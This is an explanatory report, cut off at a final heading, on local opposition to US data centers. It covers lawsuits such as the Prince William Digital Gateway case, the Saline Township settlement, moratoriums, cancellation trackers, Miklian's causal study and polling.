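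The difference is mostly timing. The port authority in Cascade Locks could still stop its project when the new members joined. A board elected after a rezoning may have to undo it, and the developer can resist. In King George County, Virginia, a new board voted in April 2024 to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land and return it to agriculture. A year later, the two sides were still negotiating and disagreed about whether Amazon's earlier agreement was enforceable.

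### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can defeat a project that has already won every local vote, as happened with the Prince William Digital Gateway. The idea came from landowners in Prince William County, Virginia, who wanted to sell to data center developers and approached county board members in late 2020. The board changed the county's long-term land-use plan in November 2022 to allow a data center corridor. In December 2023, it approved three rezonings by 4–3 after a 27-hour meeting. Opponents said the plan had grown to about 2,100 acres and as many as 37 buildings, next to a Civil War battlefield.

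A homeowners association, local residents and the American Battlefield Trust filed two lawsuits in January 2024. They argued that the county had not given the public proper notice of the hearing. A judge dismissed a challenge to the rezonings in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. In a separate ruling in August 2025, Judge Kimberly Irving declared the rezonings void.

The Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on March 31, 2026, finding that the county's advertising for the hearing had violated both state law and the county's own zoning ordinance, Potomac Local News reported in *Digital Gateway Projects Halted*. Neither court had to decide whether data centers belonged beside a battlefield. The law firm Williams Mullen concluded that courts can overturn even a large, high-profile approval because of faulty notice, and that opponents will often have legal standing to sue.

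The county board dropped its defense of the rezonings in April, and Compass Datacenters gave up its part of the Digital Gateway project. QTS, the other developer, continued alone. On July 2 it withdrew its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court and terminated the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). Data Center Watch had valued the project at $24.7 billion, nearly twice the reported $13.5 billion of Project Jarvis in St. Lucie County, Florida, which was also canceled in 2026.

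A county that loses a case over notice can usually advertise a new hearing and vote again. By 2026 the developers had no realistic hope of winning a new vote, because voters had removed the board members who supported the project. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, said the new board would not have approved it and that public opposition was "ultimately what killed the project itself," in All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026). The trust is an interested party, but the board's votes support her account. Five days after QTS gave up, the board unanimously rejected another plan, for a nearly 2,000-acre site, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). In September the board voted to end automatic approvals for data centers.

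The lawsuits gave the opponents two and a half years, during which the politics changed. But the old board's 2022 change to the land-use plan still stands, so a future board could approve data centers in the corridor without first rewriting the plan.

Opponents have also used public-meeting rules to stop construction. In Botetourt County, Virginia, a resident sued over alleged breaches of open-meetings and open-records laws. In November 2026, a judge ordered a public hearing and halted construction of a Google data center until it takes place (Dickens, 2026, *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing*). The hearing may not change the county's decision.

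Many lawsuits fail. An Illinois judge, for example, dismissed a challenge to Sangamon County's zoning approval for a hyperscale data center (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit*). Going to court also costs money, which gives established organizations an advantage over small groups of neighbors. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Rogelberg that he expected more disputes to turn into legal fights.

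### Withdrawing tax breaks

A campaign can also target a project's finances. Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* links the suspension of projects in Minnesota and South Dakota partly to the loss of tax breaks. It says lawmakers were concerned about energy use, fairness and the effect on infrastructure, but it doesn't name the projects or say how much local campaigns contributed to those concerns.

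A sales tax exemption can be worth enough to change a developer's mind. If a tenant plans to install $10 billion of servers in a state with a 6 percent sales tax, an exemption on equipment is worth $600 million, and the tenant would save again each time it replaced the servers. A neighboring state that still offers the exemption has a considerable advantage.

Removing a tax break is the route least tied to a particular site, because state lawmakers decide on most sales tax exemptions and their decision affects every data center in the state, including ones that local people want. A suspended project can resume if the legislature restores the tax break or the developer decides to build without it.

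### Moratoriums

Officials usually say they need a moratorium to study data centers and write rules for them. In Birmingham, Alabama, residents and environmental groups asked for a pause after learning of plans for a large data center. Miklian reports that the city council held a hearing on March 3, 2026, and unanimously approved a 180-day moratorium on applications for data centers of 20 MW or more.

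The moratorium covered only applications filed after that date. Two projects already in permitting, an expansion by DC Blox and an "AI Factory" planned by Nebius, could continue under the existing rules, so the moratorium gave residents a say only over later projects. It ran for 180 days, until August 30, and the council had until then to adopt permanent conditions or extend the pause.

Independence, Missouri, made an exemption like Birmingham's when it adopted its own pause, sparing a Nebius project that was already under review. Applying a new rule to such a project risks a lawsuit, so a council may exempt the proposal that caused the protests.

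A moratorium is more useful when no application is pending. A developer in St. Charles, Missouri, withdrew its zoning request in August 2025 after residents objected to the secrecy around the project and the risk of water contamination. Within days, the council passed a one-year moratorium on new applications, which all ten members sponsored, according to KCUR (2025). The moratorium kept another company from applying while the council worked out its rules.

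A city's moratorium is temporary. It applies only within the city limits, so a developer may be able to move to county land next door. Developers can also sue. In August 2026, the companies behind a 100 MW proposal on a former steel site in Gibraltar, Michigan, sued the city over its one-year moratorium (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). A small city may find it cheaper to negotiate than to defend its moratorium in court.

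Water utilities, as well as zoning boards, can impose a pause. In April 2026, a water utility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, adopted a 12-month moratorium on supplying data centers, Tom's Hardware reported. It affected a computing center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. A public university in Michigan doesn't have to go through local zoning the way a private developer does, so the water supply gave opponents leverage that a zoning moratorium might not have.

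By Miklian's count, local governments in 445 counties adopted 603 moratoriums and other restrictions on data centers between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. In 256 of those counties, no data center project was on record, so most places were preparing for proposals that might never be made. Only 19 restrictions had expired and six had been rescinded, but most were less than a year old.

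### How the Saline project went ahead

Opponents of data centers ask local officials to reject them, as officials did in Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people in Michigan. Related Digital wanted to rezone 575 acres of farmland there for a data center that Oracle and OpenAI would use. The planning commission rejected the plan, and on September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, writes that residents voted the project down, but residents themselves never voted on it.

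The developer was well prepared for a refusal. Goldman (2026) reports in *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* that it had agreed to buy the land in May and that the electric company DTE had been helping it evaluate the site since the spring. The governor's office had been talking to OpenAI about a Michigan site since February, although there is no evidence that those talks singled out Saline. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days after the board's vote.

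Related Digital's lawyers accused Saline Township of exclusionary zoning, which in Michigan can mean unreasonably barring a legitimate use of land. The township had an industrial zoning category but hadn't applied it to any land, and the lawyers called the category "mere window dressing," according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. David Landry, the lawyer defending the township, told Goldman that a municipality needs a reason to refuse something beyond not wanting it.

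No court ruled on that argument, because the township settled within weeks. Its lawyers thought the case would be hard to win, and losing could have ruined a government with an annual budget of about $1 million. The landowners were ready to add a claim for damages, and the township's insurer would pay for only part of a long defense. Even winning might not have kept the data center out, since the developer could have tried to partner with the University of Michigan.

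In October, after a two-hour closed meeting, the board voted 4–1 to settle, with the supervisor, James Marion, voting no. A judge approved the agreement as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, and construction began in November.

In return, the township got $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund (Planet Detroit, 2025). The agreement also limits noise, water use and expansion. The $14 million is about 14 times the township's annual budget but less than 0.1% of the project's cost, which Related Digital later put at $16 billion.

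#### Why residents couldn't reverse it

Michigan residents can force a referendum on some rezonings, but the consent judgment allowed the project without one. On January 14, 2026, the board rezoned the land as industrial, believing the court had ordered it to. It reversed that vote two weeks later, which left no rezoning for residents to challenge in a referendum. ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported that Landry said a court can't order a township to zone land a particular way and that the project would proceed under the judgment regardless.

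Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the road from the site, tried to join the lawsuit in December to challenge the settlement, arguing that the board hadn't properly approved it in public. In February 2026, a judge denied her request, partly because she had applied late and the deal was already difficult to undo. Another resident began a campaign to recall three board members, but the settlement would bind their successors too.

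The dispute then moved to taxes. The settlement obliged the township to approve a tax break, and in July 2026 the board first tried to base it on a value of $4.8 billion. Three days later, on legal advice, it unanimously accepted Oracle's valuation of $43 billion, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026). Oracle had asked for a 50 percent reduction in property taxes for 12 years. (Its valuation is probably so much higher than the $16 billion because it includes the servers.)

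In August, Haushalter and an attorney, Ellis Boal, asked the state tax commission to reject the tax break. They argued that the township had never held the hearing required to create an industrial development district (Michigan Advance, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues*, 2026). A similar argument defeated the Digital Gateway, but a victory here would only raise the project's tax bill, because the permission to build comes from the consent judgment.

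Saline's board refused the project at the stage when opponents usually have the most power, but an early refusal isn't enough if it is legally weak. Tract left its site in Maricopa County, Arizona, before a vote because it had alternatives nearby. Related Digital evaluated four sites in Michigan but chose Saline partly because its transmission lines had spare capacity, and the company was willing to sue.

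The township treasurer resigned in May 2026, citing threats over the project, according to 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*. The neighboring City of Saline, which is separate from the township, passed its own 12-month moratorium in January to avoid a similar dispute.

### Who runs the campaigns?

Most campaigns begin with people who live near a proposed site. They form groups online, write letters and speak at hearings. Data Center Watch notes that these groups have little money but can influence local officials, who may well know them personally. Some groups now organize in response to a rumor, before a developer has filed anything.

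Established organizations have also joined the campaigns, including local chapters of the Sierra Club and Clean Water Action, and regional groups such as Friends of the Columbia Gorge in Oregon. Their reasons differ, but a battlefield charity and a homeowners association could both sue over the same rezoning in Prince William County even if they agreed on little else.

Some opponents have an economic interest. In Marana, Arizona, a group sponsored by a political organization with ties to a labor union tried to force two referendums on a data center rezoning but gave up after the town clerk rejected its petition, AZBEX reported. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a huge data center in Utah, has claimed that national opposition groups receive Chinese money. Experts told Fortune that there was little evidence of this and that the opposition was organic.

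Coalitions connect these groups. Virginia's Data Center Reform Coalition, founded in 2023, coordinates 41 organizations. By mid-2026, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP were backing a national coalition of about 500 groups. A new group can borrow an ordinance from another county, or use published guides such as those from the Southern Environmental Law Center and the AI Now Institute, so it no longer has to work out for itself what to ask at a hearing.

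Local campaigns may quickly adopt tactics used elsewhere. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused data center applications, and seven weeks later the city council in Waterloo, Iowa, adopted a pause too. Residents had pressed for it after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. The radio report may have given them the idea, but the city's offer was a strong reason to act even without it.

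Miklian tried to measure whether shared opposition groups spread restrictions between counties. In a typical month, about one county in 900 adopted its first restriction. Where a neighboring county with a shared group had adopted one in the previous three months, the rate was 5 in 54. That higher rate rests on only five cases, and after accounting for other differences between counties, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Groups also tend to work where they expect to succeed, which could explain some of the difference. In a check of 100 of the underlying records, the source excerpts fully supported the named group in only seven.

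#### How fast is the number of groups growing?

Data Center Watch counted 142 opposition groups by March 2025, 188 by June, 396 by the end of the year and 833 by March 2026. The total grew almost sixfold in 12 months and more than doubled in the last three.

Some of that increase could come from a wider search. The first count covered only the 28 states where large technology companies were planning big data centers, and it found groups in 24 of them, averaging about six per state. By March 2026 the count covered 49 states. At six per state, 49 states would have about 290 groups, so the added states alone can't explain a total of 833. They probably explain even less than this estimate suggests, because states with few large projects should have fewer opponents.

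Data Center Watch may also be finding more groups within each state, because small groups are easier to find once data centers are a national story. The count now also includes state and national organizations. Lawmakers filed hundreds of data center bills in early 2026, and an environmental group that campaigned for one of them could count as opposition under Data Center Watch's broad definition, even if it didn't fight any particular project.

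Another problem is that Data Center Watch seems to have broadened its use of "active." Its update for spring 2025 described 53 groups as active that quarter and gave a running total of 188. Its 2026 count calls all 833 groups active. Under the narrower meaning, the number of active groups would have grown nearly sixteenfold in nine months, which is hard to believe.

Even so, much of the growth is probably real. Miklian's list of local restrictions draws on different records and shows an even faster increase, from 58 adopted in 2025 to 534 in the first ten months of 2026. This list may also miss older cases, since its compilers did most of their systematic searching in the summer of 2026. But a council vote leaves an official record, so older restrictions should be easier to find than neighborhood groups that have stopped posting.

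## Did local opposition cause the cancellations?

Local opposition clearly ended some data center projects, but nobody has established how many. Trackers list projects that met opposition and then ended or stalled, so they may include a project that the developer gave up because it never found a tenant.

In Maryland, for example, community groups objected to a 2,100-acre campus that the developer Quantum Loophole was planning, because they feared for local watersheds and the power grid. A tenant pulled out. Bisnow attributes its departure to a state law that restricted backup generators, but someone who knew only about the protests could easily have assumed that they were the cause. The legislature changed the law in 2024, Quantum Loophole later left over legal disputes, and a data center project went ahead despite the opposition.

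### What Data Center Watch claimed

Data Center Watch warned in its first report that blaming delays on opposition alone would be too simple and that "each project's circumstances must be individually assessed." But it also described the challenges facing the projects it had selected as "primarily driven by organized activist groups," which largely assumes that opposition was the cause. Its free summary for the first quarter of 2026 describes all 75 projects as "disrupted by local opposition" and omits the warning. Fortune reported that the full version also names regulation, the availability of utilities and the aging grid.

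The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) criticized the first report more sharply, writing that local groups hadn't opposed several of the large projects listed as blocked, and that the developers had simply withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Exponent misread the report. The words it quoted come from Data Center Watch's rule for counting resubmitted proposals, and all 16 project descriptions mention objections from residents or other opponents. Residents and two cities opposed Tract's Arizona campus, the clearest case of a withdrawal followed by a similar project nearby.

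Exponent made a stronger point when it noted that permitting and regulatory changes caused many of the delays. But opponents often work through the permitting process, so the two causes are hard to separate. The delay in Santa Clara, California, should be counted under both, because the planning commission refused a permit for a data center whose opponents had complained about water, power and the number of data centers already in the area.

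### How many projects would have failed anyway?

Heatmap estimates that about 40 percent of projects facing sustained opposition end in cancellation. That estimate alone doesn't show that opposition makes cancellation more likely. It needs to be compared with the cancellation rate among the 671 planned data centers that Heatmap knew of in January 2026 and didn't list as contested. If developers eventually cancel 10 percent of those, that would suggest opposition makes cancellation much more likely, while a rate of 40 percent would suggest it makes no difference.

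Peter Freed, a former Meta director, expected about 10 percent of projects to be completed, according to Gizmodo. At that rate, about 89 of the 99 contested projects would fail even if nobody protested, and the 25 canceled in 2025 would have produced two or three data centers. Freed's figure is one expert's guess, though, and a project that has reached a rezoning hearing is probably more likely to be built than the average one, because its developer has already paid for a land option, engineers and lawyers. If developers would otherwise have built half of the 25, opponents kept about a dozen data centers off those sites.

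Ohio provides better evidence of how many proposals are speculative. Tomich (2026) reports in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that by the summer of 2025, 50 customers had asked the utility AEP Ohio for 30 GW in total to supply data centers, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. New rules then required applicants to pay a nonrefundable fee to have their requests studied, and later to sign a contract with financial commitments. Developers paid for studies of 13 GW at 36 sites, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, so more than 80 percent of the original demand had dropped out.

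The starting figure is uncertain. AEP (2025) put the central Ohio queue at 38 GW in a September presentation. According to the Highland County Press, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues that the utility's numbers were inflated from the beginning. Whether developers dropped real plans or never had any makes little difference for judging the trackers, because in either case we can't assume that somebody was about to build the capacity in a utility's queue.

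The drop at this one utility, about 24 GW, was five times the 4.7 GW that Heatmap counted as canceled nationwide after local opposition in 2025. The comparison is rough because a developer may request power at several sites but intend to build at only one. Local protests may also have discouraged some applicants, but AEP Ohio attributes most of the drop to the new rules. In Egan's April 2026 figures, Ohio had 33 canceled or postponed projects, one more than Virginia, even though Virginia and Indiana lead most lists of local disputes. The rules may explain some of Ohio's total.

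Texas may have even more speculative requests. By April 2026 its grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, over 87 percent of it for data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW as phantom demand from data centers. That would be close to nine-tenths of the data center requests, about the share of projects Freed expected to fail. In Georgia, developers canceled 6 GW of projects in three months of 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built*. That is more than Heatmap's total for the country that year, though Georgia also had active opposition groups and some of the projects may appear in both figures.

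### Power, equipment and money

Shortages of power and equipment explain delays better than they explain cancellations. Of the 110 data centers that companies planned to open in 2025, 26 percent were late, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). For 2026, Sightline Climate expected delays at 30 to 50 percent of large data centers worldwide and named power, equipment and local opposition as the causes. But it had recorded only nine cancellations while tracking 777 projects, according to Latitude Media.

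This is probably because a developer waiting for equipment has usually paid for it. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that some large manufacturers have no free capacity for three to four years, and that buyers put down deposits to hold their place. A company with money and a place in the queue will generally wait. Most developers whose projects end at a rezoning hearing haven't ordered any equipment, so a transformer shortage is unlikely to have caused those cancellations. Memory chips are also an unlikely cause, although Moody's considered them a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition, according to Fortune. Chip prices matter most to a company that is about to fill a building with servers.

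A missing tenant or grid connection is a more serious rival explanation, because it can end a project before the vote. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that most cancellations occur among early projects that lack permits, committed tenants or a secured connection, the same kind that opposition commonly stops. Both causes can contribute to one cancellation. A developer with no tenant may abandon a site after one bad hearing, while a better-funded company would have hired lawyers and carried on. In that case, opposition stopped the project only because the project was already weak.

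Industrial Info Resources' figures give a rough idea of how common other causes are. By April 2026 it had recorded about 132 projects canceled for any reason and another 54 on hold. Heatmap had counted about 45 cancellations since the start of 2025 that followed local opposition. If Industrial Info Resources' count included all 45, they would make up about a third of its cancellations. The true share could be higher or lower, because the two organizations don't necessarily find the same projects.

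#### Project Jupiter

Even with detailed records, it can be impossible to tell how much of a delay each cause accounts for. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning a campus called Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle expected to deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

The original plan was to generate electricity on site with gas turbines, in two groups that would each stay just below a pollution threshold. State regulators found that each group could emit well above the threshold. In March 2026 they postponed their decision by three months and ordered a hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's planned changes. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April. The fuel cells also needed a new gas pipeline, but the state had refused to let it cross state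 land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route.

Opponents wrote many of the comments and intervened in the pipeline case, so they probably delayed the project by some months. But the permit would have been difficult to get even without them, and the pipeline still had no approved route. Under its definition, Data Center Watch could count the whole campus as delayed amid local opposition. That would be accurate, but readers could easily think the opposition caused the whole delay.

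### More proposals mean more cancellations

The number of cancellations can rise even if each project is no more likely to fail. Suppose developers had 1,000 projects awaiting approval in 2024 and opponents stopped 6 of them, or 0.6 percent. If there were 2,000 the next year and the rate stayed the same, opponents would stop 12. Heatmap counted 25, so in this example the rate would have to rise to account for the other 13.

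| Growth in pending projects, 2024 to 2025 | Cancellations expected at the 2024 rate | Cancellations left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 19 |
| 22 percent, the growth in data centers' electricity use | 7 | 18 |
| Doubled | 12 | 13 |
| Tripled | 18 | 7 |
| Slightly more than quadrupled | 25 | 0 |

No tracker appears to have published the number of projects awaiting approval in both years, so it isn't clear which row is right. That number probably grew by much more than 22 percent, but it would have had to more than quadruple to explain the whole increase.

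Growth in proposals is a stronger explanation for the rise in cancellations in early 2026. Heatmap counted 21 cancellations in the second half of 2025, or about 10 a quarter, and about 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the national queue of large power requests at over 500 GW in December 2025 and over 1,000 GW by June 2026. If the number of real projects also doubled, opponents may have been stopping the same share as before. But the queue includes many speculative requests, so it may have grown faster than the number of projects that reached a local board.

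*Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly argues that the backlash is only possible because of the boom. It cites an advocacy group's count of 2,788 data centers in development. The 20 cancellations in the first quarter would be 0.7 percent of those.

Growth in proposals can explain why cancellations increase each year, but not what caused each one. Opponents might have been decisive in all 25 cancellations in 2025 even if the cancellation rate hadn't changed since 2024. The surge of local restrictions in 2026 also suggests that local governments became more willing to refuse projects. Most of the counties with restrictions had no recorded project, so an increase in proposals there can't explain the surge.

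### Do local restrictions stop construction?

The most ambitious attempt to answer this is a November 2026 study by Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, which matches his list of 603 local restrictions to 2,191 data center projects. He first looked at when counties acted, and then at whether developers were less likely to start building in counties that acted early.

#### When counties act

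A project announcement makes a restriction much more likely, at least for a while. Among the counties Miklian could use, about one in a thousand adopted its first restriction in a typical month. In the month of an announcement and the five months after it, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, so nearly 2 percent of counties with a recent announcement adopted one each month. The increase then fell to less than half a point. Miklian compared counties within the same calendar month, so the national wave of restrictions in 2026 can't easily explain the difference.

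Miklian followed 274 counties with a dated first announcement. Of these, 33 adopted their first restriction in the first six months after the announcement, nine in the following six, and 12 in the second year. This is good evidence that a proposal prompts a local reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction stops the proposal.

#### Whether developers build

To examine this question, Miklian used 898 projects whose county and announcement month were known. For 110 of them, a local government in the same county had adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. Developers had started construction on 16 percent of those projects by October 2026, compared with 47 percent of the rest.

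| Projects | Number | Construction started | Difference from all other projects, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In counties with an early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.9 points lower |
| Of these, opposition on record before the restriction | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points lower |
| Of these, no opposition on record before it | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points lower |
| All other projects | 788 | 370 (47%) | – |

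Most of the gap between 16 and 47 percent comes from the projects' age. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those had at most ten months to begin construction. Even a data center that residents support often takes longer than that.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose restrictions make no difference, and that by October 2026 developers have started 15 percent of the projects they announced that year and 55 percent of the older ones. In the restricted counties, with 86 new projects and 24 old ones, they would have started about 24 percent. If a fifth of the projects elsewhere were new, they would have started 47 percent of those. The gap would be 23 points even though the restrictions had no effect.

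Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size. The gap shrank to 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 16.8 points lower to 2.0 points higher. Restrictions may have prevented many starts or none. The best guess is still that they prevented some, because a gap of 7.9 points would mean about a third fewer starts than expected. The estimate also stayed negative when Miklian used other time windows, though every interval included zero.

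The data may understate any effect of the restrictions. Miklian matched restrictions to projects by county, but many restrictions applied only within a single city or township. Others exempted projects already under review, including one of the 110, the Nebius project in Independence, Missouri. When Miklian excluded that project, the gap grew slightly, to 8.8 points, and the interval still included zero.

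#### A larger gap without recorded protests

After adjustment, construction starts were 20.2 points lower in counties where Miklian had no record of opposition before the vote, but only 1.4 points lower where residents had already organized. The difference is 18.8 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Miklian had expected projects to do worst in the counties with earlier opposition, which is the pattern that should appear if protests were what made restrictions effective.

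Miklian suggests that residents may organize once a developer files for a permit, when a moratorium on new applications may come too late to cover the project. Opponents may also focus on the projects that look most likely to go ahead. But a county board that acts before anyone protests may be dealing with an early and perhaps speculative plan. In either case, protests would be more common at stronger projects without having helped them.

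Residents may also have protested in some of the 39 cases without any of Miklian's four sources recording it. Only one of the 39 projects had started, and with so few projects, two more starts would have raised the share from 3 to 8 percent.

#### Which came first?

Developers had canceled 24 of the 110 projects by October 2026. The restriction came first in eight cases, the cancellation came first in ten, and both fell in the same month in the other six. A restriction can't have caused a cancellation that preceded it, so restrictions could have contributed to at most 14 of the 24.

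Subtracting these 24 from the 95 cancellations in the whole sample leaves 71 among the other 788 projects, or 9 percent. The rate in counties with early restrictions was 22 percent, which looks like strong evidence that restrictions work. But if only the cancellations that could have followed a restriction count, the rate is between 7 and 13 percent, about the same as elsewhere. (These projects were newer on average and had less time to fail, so the comparison may still understate an effect.)

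Opponents may still have caused the other ten cancellations. In St. Charles, Missouri, for instance, protests may have caused both the developer's withdrawal and the moratorium that followed within days. Miklian's construction estimate measures only the effect of restrictions, and opponents have other ways to stop a project.

#### Claims that go further than the estimates

Miklian describes his comparisons as associations in the study's limitations section, but he makes stronger claims in the abstract and introduction. In the introduction, he writes that restrictions adopted within six months are more likely to halt construction than later ones. The main comparison doesn't test this, because it compares projects with early restrictions to all other projects, including many in counties with no restriction. The interval for its estimate also includes zero.

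In the abstract, he also describes a "strong proximity spillover effect" between neighboring counties, although in the body of the study he calls his test of neighbors with a shared opposition group inconclusive. He writes in the abstract that local media helped residents resist. But in the five months after an announcement month, 11 of the 82 counties where journalists had covered the project adopted restrictions, compared with 10 of the 82 where they hadn't.

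The study is still valuable because it starts from a list of projects, including ones nobody opposed, which gives it a comparison group that trackers starting from disputes lack. But its results so far could mean either that restrictions stop a fair number of data centers or that they mostly affect projects that weren't ready to build.

### What happens at public meetings

In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) collected nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states and found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers. The share of meetings that discussed them rose from less than 1 percent in early 2023 to nearly 10 percent in spring 2026. Attention to casinos and drug treatment clinics, which neighbors also often resist, stayed roughly flat, so the increase isn't just because people have become more hostile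 to development in general.

The researchers used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to label who was speaking and whether they supported or opposed data centers. In meetings where only officials discussed data centers, positive remarks outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points. Where members of the public did most of the talking, negative remarks led by about 60 points. The model agreed with the researchers only 74 percent of the time on whether a passage came from an official. But it rarely confused support with opposition, and the gap is too large for a modest error rate to explain.

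Rauh and colleagues didn't look at what happened to the projects, but their findings make it more plausible that local opposition leads boards to refuse data centers. If officials generally start out more favorable than the residents who come to speak, a board that refuses a data center after a crowded hearing has probably responded to the crowd. The evidence would be weaker if officials had been just as hostile from the start, because they might have refused anyway.

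### Where is the causal claim strong?

The best evidence comes from cases where a developer was still trying to build and someone with the power to stop the project did so because of the opposition. The recall in Cascade Locks, Oregon, is the clearest case, followed by the zoning change in Peculiar, Missouri. Either project might eventually have failed for lack of financing, but that isn't why they ended when they did.

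Of the six blocked projects in Data Center Watch's first report, public bodies ended only those two, which were worth $1.6 billion together. The developers withdrew the other four, which were worth $16.2 billion, or about 90 percent of the blocked value. Whether local opposition caused those four cancellations depends on why the developers withdrew.

Those reasons are hard to verify. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw before a vote so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public rejection. A developer also has little to gain from announcing that it couldn't find a tenant. Latitude Media describes a $1 billion project in Michigan that a local official linked to Meta. The developers withdrew their rezoning request in December 2025 after months of protests. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang called such resistance "a true material driver of attrition." She is probably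 right about this case, since Meta could easily have paid for the project, but this assumes Meta was involved.

A developer's later actions can be more informative than its statements. DC Blox returned to its site near Richmond, Virginia, with a smaller building farther from homes, which suggests that the complaints had been the problem. Tract announced a larger campus within months of leaving its first Arizona site, so it hadn't run out of money or interest. But that campus also makes it harder to say that the region lost a data center. In Northeastern University's *The Rising Cost of Data Center Pushback*, Professor Aldrich says that developers facing organized resistance relocate rather than stop building.

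The claim that local opposition was the cause is weakest for delays and for projects that had several problems at once, such as those in Minnesota and South Dakota, whose suspension Data Center Watch links partly to lost tax breaks. Even where opponents won decisively, the data center might not have been built anyway. A lawsuit ended the Digital Gateway in Virginia, but Knuhtsen and colleagues count Compass's withdrawal from it among a group of cancellations in which nearly all the projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement.

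### What data would settle the rest?

To test whether opposition caused cancellations, researchers would need a list of projects that includes the ones nobody opposed. For each project, they would need the dates when the developer secured land, power, a tenant and financing, when opposition began, and when the project ended. They could then compare contested projects with uncontested ones that were equally far along. Data Center Watch sells project-level data, but its records start from disputes, so researchers would have to combine them with an inventory like Miklian's. They would also have to follow each developer after a cancellation to find out whether it built somewhere else.

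Only 15 of the 110 projects in Miklian's restricted counties had a full year of follow-up by September 2026. All of them will have had at least a year by late 2027, and it should then be clearer whether developers had given up or were only waiting.

Close votes would be an even fairer test. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved the Midlothian data center by 3–2, and Prince William County approved the Digital Gateway by 4–3. Projects approved by one vote are probably similar to those rejected by one vote, so a researcher could collect many such decisions and check several years later which developers had a data center running, on the same site or another. If most of the narrowly approved projects were never built either, the refusals prevented much less investment than the announced value of the rejected projects.

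## How have voters and state governments responded?

Nearly every poll and local ballot in 2026 went against data centers, and some governors began to act. New York has paused permits for large data centers for up to a year, and Texas has stopped approving new grid connections for them until it finishes an audit. But no state legislature appears to have enacted a pause of its own. The issue also probably moved fewer votes between the parties than election coverage suggested.

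### What do the polls show?

A Heatmap Pro survey in September 2025 found that 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data center in their neighborhood, making data centers less popular than gas-fired power plants, Heatmap News reported. In a Gallup poll published in May 2026, roughly 71 percent of adults opposed building one in their area and barely a quarter favored it, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an NBC News exit poll at the November midterms found 76 percent opposition.

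These results are hard to compare because the questions were worded differently. Someone who wouldn't mind a data center but wouldn't welcome one counts against the industry in Heatmap's result, but might have told Gallup that they were in favor. Heatmap's result was better for the industry even though its wording was less favorable. If everyone who didn't welcome a data center is counted as an opponent, opposition in September 2025 was 56 percent, still 15 points below Gallup's figure eight months later. Unless the polls had very different samples or introduced the subject differently, opinion of data centers worsened considerably between the polls.

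The rise from Gallup's 71 percent to NBC's 76 percent is less meaningful because NBC asked people who had just voted, after months of campaign advertising about data centers, while Gallup asked adults in general.

Both questions were also about a data center nearby, and a person can oppose one nearby but still want the country to build them. In Ohio, at least, the objection goes beyond people's own neighborhoods. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

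| Poll | Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | September 2025 | Americans | Welcoming one in your neighborhood | 44% would |
| Gallup | May 2026 | US adults | Building one in your area | 71% opposed, about 25% in favor |
| Bowling Green State University | October 2026 | Ohioans | A temporary ban on new construction | 71% in favor |
| NBC News exit poll | November 2026 | Midterm voters | A new one in your community | 76% would oppose it |

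#### Do opponents live near data centers?

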